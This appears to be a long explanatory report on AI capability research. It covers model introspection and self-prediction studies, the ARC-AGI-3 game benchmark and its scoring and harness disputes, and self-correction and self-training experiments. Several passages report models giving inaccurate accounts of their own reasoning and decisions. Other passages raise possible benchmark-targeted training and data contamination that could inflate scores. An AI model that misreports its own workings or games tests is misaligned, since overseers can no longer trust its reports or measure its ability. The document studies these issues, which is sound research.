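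Later work on open-weight models confirms the detection but casts doubt on whether models can reliably identify what they detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), led by Macar and Yang, found modest detection rates with no false alarms. The ability was absent after pretraining and emerged during later training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably say what it was. Lindsey found a similar result with random patterns that represented no known concept. At high strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected 9 in 100 of them and named words with no discernible connection to one another.

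A mechanism that detects unusual activity would explain much of this. It would meet the causal requirement because it depends on the model's internal state, but it would do little to explain ordinary decisions, which involve no unusual activity.

### Predicting what would change an answer

Users more often want to know why a model made a decision. One way to answer is with a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. Its counterfactual might be that it would have predicted low risk if the reading had been 110. A doctor can check this by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

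Mayne and colleagues made such checks exhaustive by using tasks with few possible inputs. In one task, a model had to predict from age and education whether an American earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could record the model's decision for every one. They then knew the smallest change that would reverse any decision.

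Without further instructions, models proposed changes that nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time in all three tasks. But when asked to turn a cheap house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with four floors, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet. Readers learn almost nothing from this answer about where the model's prediction changes, because anyone would expect a house that large to be expensive.

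When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, the seven models' average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

The reasoning models could compare the sizes of changes almost perfectly, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. Unstable decisions were not the obstacle either, since 91% of one model's failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. A more likely cause is that, in 30 chains of thought, a DeepSeek model treated the decision as one made by some external system and never considered what it would decide itself. Telling it to predict its own decisions raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer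 and Zafar, 2025) also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual reasoning.

The models in these studies are now old, but newer ones make similar mistakes. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school arithmetic problem, and both correctly answered 623. When a short misleading statement was added to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models were asked in a separate conversation whether the addition would change their answer, and both said no, perhaps because they recognised that it should not.

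That example comes from a benchmark with nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a given task would call at least one built-in function from a list. The code did so in one of five samples.

Zeng and colleagues subtract from a model's score the score of a guesser that knows only how often the model behaves in each way. If additions to a prompt change a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so a model that scores 95% has shown no knowledge of particular cases. On this measure, models did better than the guesser on many tasks, but more capable models did not consistently do better than weaker ones.

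### Training a model to describe itself

Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives a model little reason to predict its own behaviour. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested whether extra training would help. They first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by training them on the choices of 100 imaginary people, including Macbeth choosing a flat. Each person weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and chose the option with the larger total Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is an attribute's value and wᵢ its weight. The weights never appeared in the training text, and because they were random, the models could not guess them from common sense.

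The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it actually applied, then asked it in new conversations to state them. A correlation of 1 would mean the stated weights rose and fell exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The original models, without the new preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers then used accurate reports for half of the imaginary people as training examples and tested on the other half. They also tested decisions for which they had installed no preferences.

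| Model and kind of preference | Before training in self-report | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, installed | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, installed | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, its own | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The training therefore taught the models something more general than one set of answers. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. A model trained to choose flats with high ceilings may also learn to say that it values high ceilings, without basing that statement on whatever drives its choices.

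In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared models' explanations of themselves with other models' explanations of them. In one experiment, they added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. Without this training, Qwen3-8B got both right 9% of the time, largely because it rarely predicted any change.

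Qwen might simply be better at such predictions than Llama, but in another experiment, Llama beat Qwen by 76 points to 70 at describing what kind of text activated particular features inside Llama. A much larger Llama model scored only 64, but reached 74 when the researchers first taught it to translate between the two networks' patterns of activity. Llama 3, an earlier version of the model being described, did as well as that model itself. So the advantage in this experiment seems to come from having similar internal patterns, which closely related models can share.

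Other comparisons found no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, training made Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B much better at judging claims about their own behaviour, but each did equally well when trained on the other's behaviour. Zeng and colleagues also improved self-prediction through reinforcement learning, and in one of their tests Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. A comparison between Qwen and an OpenAI model, however, did show an advantage for self-prediction. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were no better at judging their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick tokens, than that of other models.

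Training clearly makes a model's descriptions of itself more accurate. This is useful even if the model isn't introspecting, provided someone checks the descriptions against its behaviour. But an outside model given the same examples can often answer questions about the first model's behaviour just as well.

### The part of the network that feeds reports

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how a small change in activity at one layer alters the chance of each token, immediately or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

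J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is the activity at the chosen layer, h_final is the activity at the last layer, and E is the average over prompts and positions. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves, for each token, a pattern that makes the model more likely to write that token at some point. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activity that can be formed by combining a small number of these patterns.

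In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the strongest internal pattern was the one for "soccer". When the researchers replaced it with the "rugby" pattern, the model answered "rugby".

They also split the full pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%.

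The method produces part of this contrast by selecting patterns for their influence on words. Stronger evidence comes from tasks in which the concept never appears in the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the internal "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Removing the strongest J-space patterns throughout a text left the model fluent and able to recall facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell nearly to zero. Models therefore reason with at least some of the internal states they can report.

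Much of the network's computation does not go through the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model had to name its language, name a famous author who wrote in that language, or continue the text. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

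Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds may have a similar explanation. If its two parallel calculations lie outside the part of the network that its reports draw on, it can describe only the textbook method. This is a guess, because the experiments used different models. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model they tested would make up an answer when it had nothing to report. When they injected nothing but began its reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, the concept it was most likely to name was "elephant".

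### How well people report their own reasons

People also give false reasons for what they do. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with the same general theories an observer would use. In several of their studies, participants' explanations were no more accurate than observers' guesses, so people can fail the observer test too.

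In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

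Lindsey ran a loosely similar test on Claude Opus 4.1 by inserting the out-of-place word "bread" into one of its replies. When asked about the word, the model answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the network's earlier activity, the model described the word as intended. Its answer apparently depended on a record of its earlier state, which the injection had falsified. An irrelevant word is easier to notice than an exchanged photograph, so the test does not show that the model is less prone than people to accepting a choice it did not make.

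People also misdescribe their own mental processes, so the same failure in a model does not rule out early general intelligence. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found between the weights people report and those they use is about 0.80. Their trained models came close, at 0.74 and 0.75, while the untrained models reached only 0.54 and 0.50. Other studies have found people much less accurate than 0.80.

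Human error does not make a model's explanations more reliable. A doctor who acts on a false account of what would have changed a diagnosis is misled, even if colleagues often make the same mistake. The psychologists also designed their experiments to expose errors, choosing influences that people had little reason to notice, such as the position of a stocking. By contrast, someone who has just added 36 and 59 on paper can usually say whether they carried the one. Mayne and colleagues did not give their income and house-price tasks to people, so it is unknown whether an ordinary adult would be better than the models at identifying the point at which their own judgment would change.

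## Can a model learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment as efficiently as a person?

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026 as a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, tests learning with games that have no instructions. Unlike an Erdős conjecture, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle or a METR software task, these games come without a stated goal. People often face the same situation, for instance when they try to work an unfamiliar machine.

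### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The player knows which actions are available but not what they do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The player has to explore, infer the rules from what changes, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

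Each game has at least six levels. Random moves sometimes complete the first, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of a language or culture would not help. They also ran up to a million random moves to check that a player could not pass any level after the first by luck.

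ARC Prize published 25 of the games, which are easier than the rest. It reserves 55 for its competition and uses another 55 to test commercial models. Official scores come from the games used to test commercial models, which ARC Prize calls semi-private because the companies that run the models could in principle record them.

A model's weights do not change while it plays, so anything it learns about a game must be in what the harness passes on to later turns.

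### Scoring by actions

A model scores zero on any level it does not complete. For a completed level, the score is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline. In ARC Prize's example, the baseline is 10 actions, so a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In an official test, the last model would not finish, because ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline to limit costs. Only moves in the game count as actions, however long the model reasons between them.

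Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that plays the first four perfectly and fails the fifth gets 67%. ARC Prize caps each level's score at 115%, so very efficient play on one level can make up for slower play on another, but a lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. The final score is the average over all games.

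### What "humans solve 100%" means

To set the baselines, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants got one attempt at each game, with no instructions. About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and revised or dropped the rest.

Humans can therefore solve 100% of the games by design. The figure means that at least two people solved each game, and it doesn't show how many games a typical person can solve. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

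OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recordings that the average tester scored 48% under ARC Prize's formula. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible because testers finished the game in only 42% of attempts, and partly finished games also earn points. People would probably score lower on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize describes as much harder for both people and AI.

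The human baseline h also sets a standard above average ability, because it is the median number of actions among only the people who completed the level. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline comes from the slower of the two and ignores the other twelve. The contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI was misleading, because the human figure was the share of games that at least two people had solved, while the AI figure was an efficiency score. In *momom2's Shortform*, the blogger momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing an analysis to get the desired result. That seems too harsh, since ARC Prize disclosed its rules and released the recordings. On the public games, the average person's 48% would have been a fairer comparison, and it is still far above the models of early 2026.

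### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs by these two models on the public games. Its staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

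In the most frequent failure, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it. The game cd82 requires the player to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had identified one key that turned the container and another that dipped it, but it never combined the two actions, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook these games for games they had seen in training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout. It wasted its moves testing that idea and also scored 0%.

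Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions by acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from the mistake. The first of ka59's seven levels makes up only 1/28 of the score, and Opus 4.7 ended with 2.04%.

Many people got stuck on ka59 too. Three of the ten testers never completed the first level, and two more got no further than Opus 4.7 did. But the models also failed at nearly all the other games, including cd82, which eight of eleven people solved.

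The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 produced more ideas but did not commit to the right ones. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect the game depends on, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct because the model did not return its reasoning in the standard test. ARC Prize had to run it in a separate mode that prompted it to describe its interpretation of the game.

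### The rise to 30%

Scores rose quickly in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's model on 24 July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic had not explained the jump, and targeted training was a plausible factor. If Anthropic had trained the model on similar games, the score would be weaker evidence that it can learn unfamiliar environments.

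A developer could do this without seeing the private games. The launch paper describes how a model could invent similar tasks, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check, repeating this for millions of tasks. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier grid puzzles, deliberately or not. When it gave Gemini 3 a puzzle written only as numbers, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt contained no colour code and did not name the test. To reduce the risk in ARC-AGI-3, the designers gave the private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones.

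### What OpenAI's two settings changed

On 29 July, OpenAI published its own explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold no more than about 42 grids. People take about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of the game vc33, so the start of a level could drop out of a model's record before the model reached the end.

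OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

This result casts doubt on part of ARC Prize's failure analysis. A player that forgets its reasoning after each move will often complete a level without learning the game, even if it is good at inferring rules. GPT-5.5 may therefore have failed partly because it could not remember its earlier reasoning. Whether this applies to Opus 4.7 is less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered.

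The Decoder's headline comparison is unfair because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the easier public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones. The Decoder also reports Chollet's response to OpenAI's results. He said that harnesses made for the benchmark should not be used, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. He conceded that different settings could make comparisons between companies less equal, and asked testers to report their settings and costs clearly.

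### One model, two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize published scores from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward notes selected by the model. The provider adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had recommended. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

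| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

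Many news reports, including earlier ones from TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from Sol's 7.8%.

One reading of the table is that the standard harness understates what Astra can do. The model is the same in both columns, and the adapter adds general memory features rather than strategies for the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it is an unusual handicap. The human testers also remembered their thoughts between moves. On runs solved under both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

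The other reading is that the adapter supplies part of the ability. ARC Prize says the standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. On this view, deciding what to remember is part of learning, so software that manages a model's memory does some of the learning for it. TNW similarly describes what scored 99.9% as an assembled system rather than a model.

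A high score can come from the harness rather than the model. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A less extreme one, which researchers at Duke University built with only three games in mind, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize took the uneven result as evidence that this kind of engineering does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

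The provider adapter did not have this problem, since Astra solved nearly all of the 55 semi-private games with it. That makes the first reading more convincing, at least for the comparison with people. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers cannot use the adapter. This is a good reason to rank models by the standard harness, but it doesn't show that Astra's result depended on outside help with the games. Astra's much lower scores on the standard harness suggest that it is poor at choosing what to write down for itself, which matters more in work that requires lasting memory.

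Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort. How the system kept its history therefore mattered far more than how long it reasoned before each move.

It is harder to tell which of the adapter's features improved the score. If the "none" effort setting means that Astra wrote no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation. With the standard harness, Astra also did better at no effort than at low effort, possibly because it then reasoned in its visible replies, which that harness carries forward. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

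### Perception or planning

Some of the earlier failures may have come from difficulty reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the pictures in five of the public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, cleared every level of all five text versions. These versions may be easier than the originals, because they drop the spatial part of some puzzles.

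In November 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also argued that perception limits scores more than planning does. Its system scored 16.53% on the competition's hidden games. Competition programs run without internet access, so they can't use a commercial model such as Astra. This newer score therefore isn't evidence that frontier models have got worse.

ARC Prize disagrees that perception was the problem, because Opus 4.6 could solve the tr87 variant with the Duke harness even though it received the grids in the same format. But that harness also let the model run Python code on its past observations, which could help it read the grids as well as plan its moves. The Duke result therefore does not rule out a perceptual problem in the older models. Astra evidently reads the grids well enough.

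### Fewer actions than people

With the provider adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics, although it had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. The baseline excludes everyone who failed a level, so Astra's lead over a typical tester is probably larger than these figures indicate.

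Astra kept track of the games in its own notation. In s5i5, where the player has to change the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for two colours. In another game, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced in one short line. ARC Prize had seen such notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information. Astra also turned rules into an ordered list of moves in these notes, while GPT-5.5 had sometimes named the right rule without making a plan from it.

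ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs to handle combat and the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened in the game. This is a clear case of learning from feedback, because Astra corrected its rules when the game showed a prediction was wrong, whereas in refinement loops a model criticises its own answer. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so ARC Prize does not treat these runs as comparable with the human results.

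Scoring by the number of actions favours careful players. Human testers earned $5 for each game they solved and no bonus for saving moves, so they had good reason to press keys quickly and see what happened. Astra could reason at length before every move without lowering its score. It needed less experience inside each game than people did, but the action count leaves out its experience from training, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would include.

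People solved games for about a tenth of what Astra cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78, plus a $5 bonus for a solution. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that is about $35 per solved game. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a participant's brain uses in a whole session would cost 0.6 cents as electricity, but this figure is less comparable because the price of running Astra covers far more than electricity.

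### The limits of the games

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to this model, Live Science reports. But ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

ARC Prize had earlier cited the gap between people and AI on these games as proof that AGI did not yet exist. It says it also made clear at launch that saturating the test would not be proof of AGI. These positions are consistent. If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as a person, a system must be able to learn simple games to qualify, but it may do so and still be unable to learn many other things.

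It cites the games' design as the reason for caution. Their format is narrow, and their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Their goals are also closed-ended, because the designer has already decided what counts as winning, even though the player has to discover it. Someone starting a new job, by contrast, has to cope with chance and with other people, and may have to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

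## Can a model correct and train itself without outside help?

When Astra misread a game in ARC-AGI-3, the next frame could reveal the mistake. Few tasks provide this kind of feedback. If a user asks a model to plan a study or interpret a contract, nothing happens to show which parts of the answer are wrong. The model can improve the answer without outside help only if it can tell a better version from a worse one.

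Self-correction and self-training both depend on a model's ability to judge its own outputs. In self-correction, a model criticises its answer and then revises it, without any change to its weights. In self-training, developers update the model's weights by training it on outputs that it produced and selected.

### Recognising a better answer

The generation–verification gap is how much better a model is at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. The gap is wide for sudoku, since checking a completed grid takes far less work than filling it in. A model that does not know the date of an obscure battle has little to check a proposed date against, so the gap there is narrow.

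Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 40% of the time. It writes two independent answers and picks one. Both are right 16% of the time and both are wrong 36% of the time, so the choice matters only in the other 48%. If the model picks the right answer in 80% of those cases, its accuracy rises to 16% + 0.8 × 48%, or about 54%. If it picks correctly only half the time, its accuracy is 16% + 0.5 × 48%, or 40%, the same as before.

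A model can generate two independent answers, each right with probability p, and then choose one. If it chooses correctly with probability q when exactly one is right, its accuracy is p(1 − p)(2q − 1) higher than with a single answer. This gain is negative when q is below one half, so a model that chooses correctly less than half the time does worse than if it had answered once. The gain also shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, because the two answers are then usually both wrong or both right.

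Comparing the two raw percentages can therefore mislead, because a coin toss between two answers picks correctly half the time. A model that picks correctly 50% of the time is doing no better than chance at recognising correct answers, even if it produces them only 40% of the time.

### Early attempts at self-correction

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, sometimes several times. This helped with tasks such as improving a dialogue reply, but hardly helped with school arithmetic, where the model usually found nothing to criticise in its wrong answers. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, an agent attempts a task, receives a signal about whether it succeeded, and writes a note on what went wrong to use in its next attempt. For programming tasks, the signal came from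 running tests that the model had written.

Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues published "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet". They pointed out that some earlier experiments had used the correct answer, information a user would not have, to decide when the model should stop revising. Without that information, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds of self-review.

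Such a fall can easily happen when a model is already accurate. Out of 1,000 answers, GPT-4 would start with 955 right and 45 wrong. If it changed 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, it would lose about 48, more than the 45 it could gain by correcting every mistake.

### Changing course in the middle of an answer

All three papers predate reasoning models, which often write "wait" and try something else unprompted. DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1 presented such a passage as an "aha moment". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether these changes of approach help. They trained three small models with the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used. The models worked on cryptic crosswords, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid.

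The researchers saved copies of each model during training and collected more than a million chains of thought from them. GPT-4o marked the chains in which the model dropped one strategy for another. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators about as well as experts agree with one another.

Only 6.3% of the chains contained a change of course, and the share did not grow with training. These chains were also less likely to end in a correct answer. The changes may not have caused the wrong answers, because a model probably changes course more often on problems it is failing to solve.

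d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore set a stricter definition of an "aha moment". Earlier copies of the model had to fail the problem consistently and rarely change course on it. The current copy then had to succeed more often in chains with a change than in its chains overall. Almost no cases qualified.

Forcing the models to reconsider worked better. The researchers gave them the question again with an added line, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They also measured each model's uncertainty during its first answer using average entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. When the first answer was uncertain, the added line raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by 8.4 points, with smaller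 gains on the two kinds of puzzle.

These models could therefore find better answers on a second attempt, but they did not make one at the right moments by themselves. Choosing those moments did not require knowing the correct answer, since the entropy was calculated from the model's own probabilities. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation of a second attempt.

The largest of the three models had 8 billion weights, and the smallest solved almost none of the Rush Hour boards before or after training. Frontier models may recheck their work more usefully than these three. There is little evidence against this, though *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* also found that apparent rechecking late in a chain of reasoning had little effect on the answer.

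### Feedback from tests and tools

A failed test, such as a program crash or a proof step that Lean rejects, gives a model information that it can't get by judging its own work. The failure shows that something is wrong even if the model was confident in its answer.

ARC Prize's technical report on its 2025 competition identified the refinement loop as the year's main theme. In this loop, a system proposes a solution to one puzzle, then repeatedly gets feedback and revises it. Chollet's grid puzzles suit this method because each comes with solved examples. A system can write its guess at the rule as a program, run it on the examples and check which cells are wrong. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score on the second version of the puzzles from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from less than $1 to about $31.

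A program that reproduces every example may still contain the wrong rule and fail on the new grid, but the loop can safely reject any program that gets an example wrong, because its rule must be wrong.

Tests that a model writes for itself are less dependable. Suppose a model writes a function to count the working days between two dates but leaves out public holidays. Its tests will probably leave them out too, in which case the faulty function will pass even though the computer runs the tests correctly.

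### One round of self-training

Self-training usually repeats four steps: posing tasks, attempting them, selecting some of the attempts and retraining on those. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of this loop, which differ mainly in where the tasks come from and what judges the attempts.

In Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, the model invents its own programming puzzles and then solves them. The method needs no human examples, but it does need a computer to run the code, both to confirm that each puzzle is valid and to check the answer. INTUITOR, from the same year, starts from existing questions and has no outside check on the answers, so it uses the model's confidence in an answer as the reward.

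Everything new in the loop comes from the selection step. If developers retrained a model on all its own outputs, it would only learn to copy itself, and imperfectly, because a finite sample leaves out some of the rarer things it can write. After many rounds, these rarer outputs disappear, which researchers call model collapse. A good selector counters this by removing mistakes, but a bad one can speed it up.

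### The model's verdicts against the true answers

Qi and colleagues measured how much worse a model does when it relies on its own verdicts. They mostly used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Anna says "Ben and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, because her statement would then be false. So she is a knave, and because her statement is a lie, Ben must be a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, which a program can check, and puzzles with more people are harder. With eight people, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations.

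One copy of the model wrote several solutions to each puzzle. Another copy judged each solution several times, and the researchers labelled a solution right or wrong only if the verdicts agreed often enough, for instance 60% of the time. They then trained the model on pairs of an approved answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ to the same puzzle by minimising

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

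Here π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula's value falls as the approved answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with labels from the true solutions. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles with two to eight people.

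| Training | Labels from the model | Labels from the true solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round, on puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Two rounds, on 2–3 and then 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Self-training worked, even on puzzles larger than any in the training set. Training on true labels worked better, by 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. Qi and colleagues put the gap at 8 to 13 points, but the 13-point figure exaggerates the difference because it compares one round of self-training with two rounds of training, the second with true labels.

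Model size mattered a great deal. Gemma 3 1B started at 7.8%. Self-training raised its score to 8.4% at best, and lowered it at three of the four thresholds for agreement among its verdicts. Training with true labels raised it to 12.5%, so the model could learn the task but could not judge its own answers reliably.

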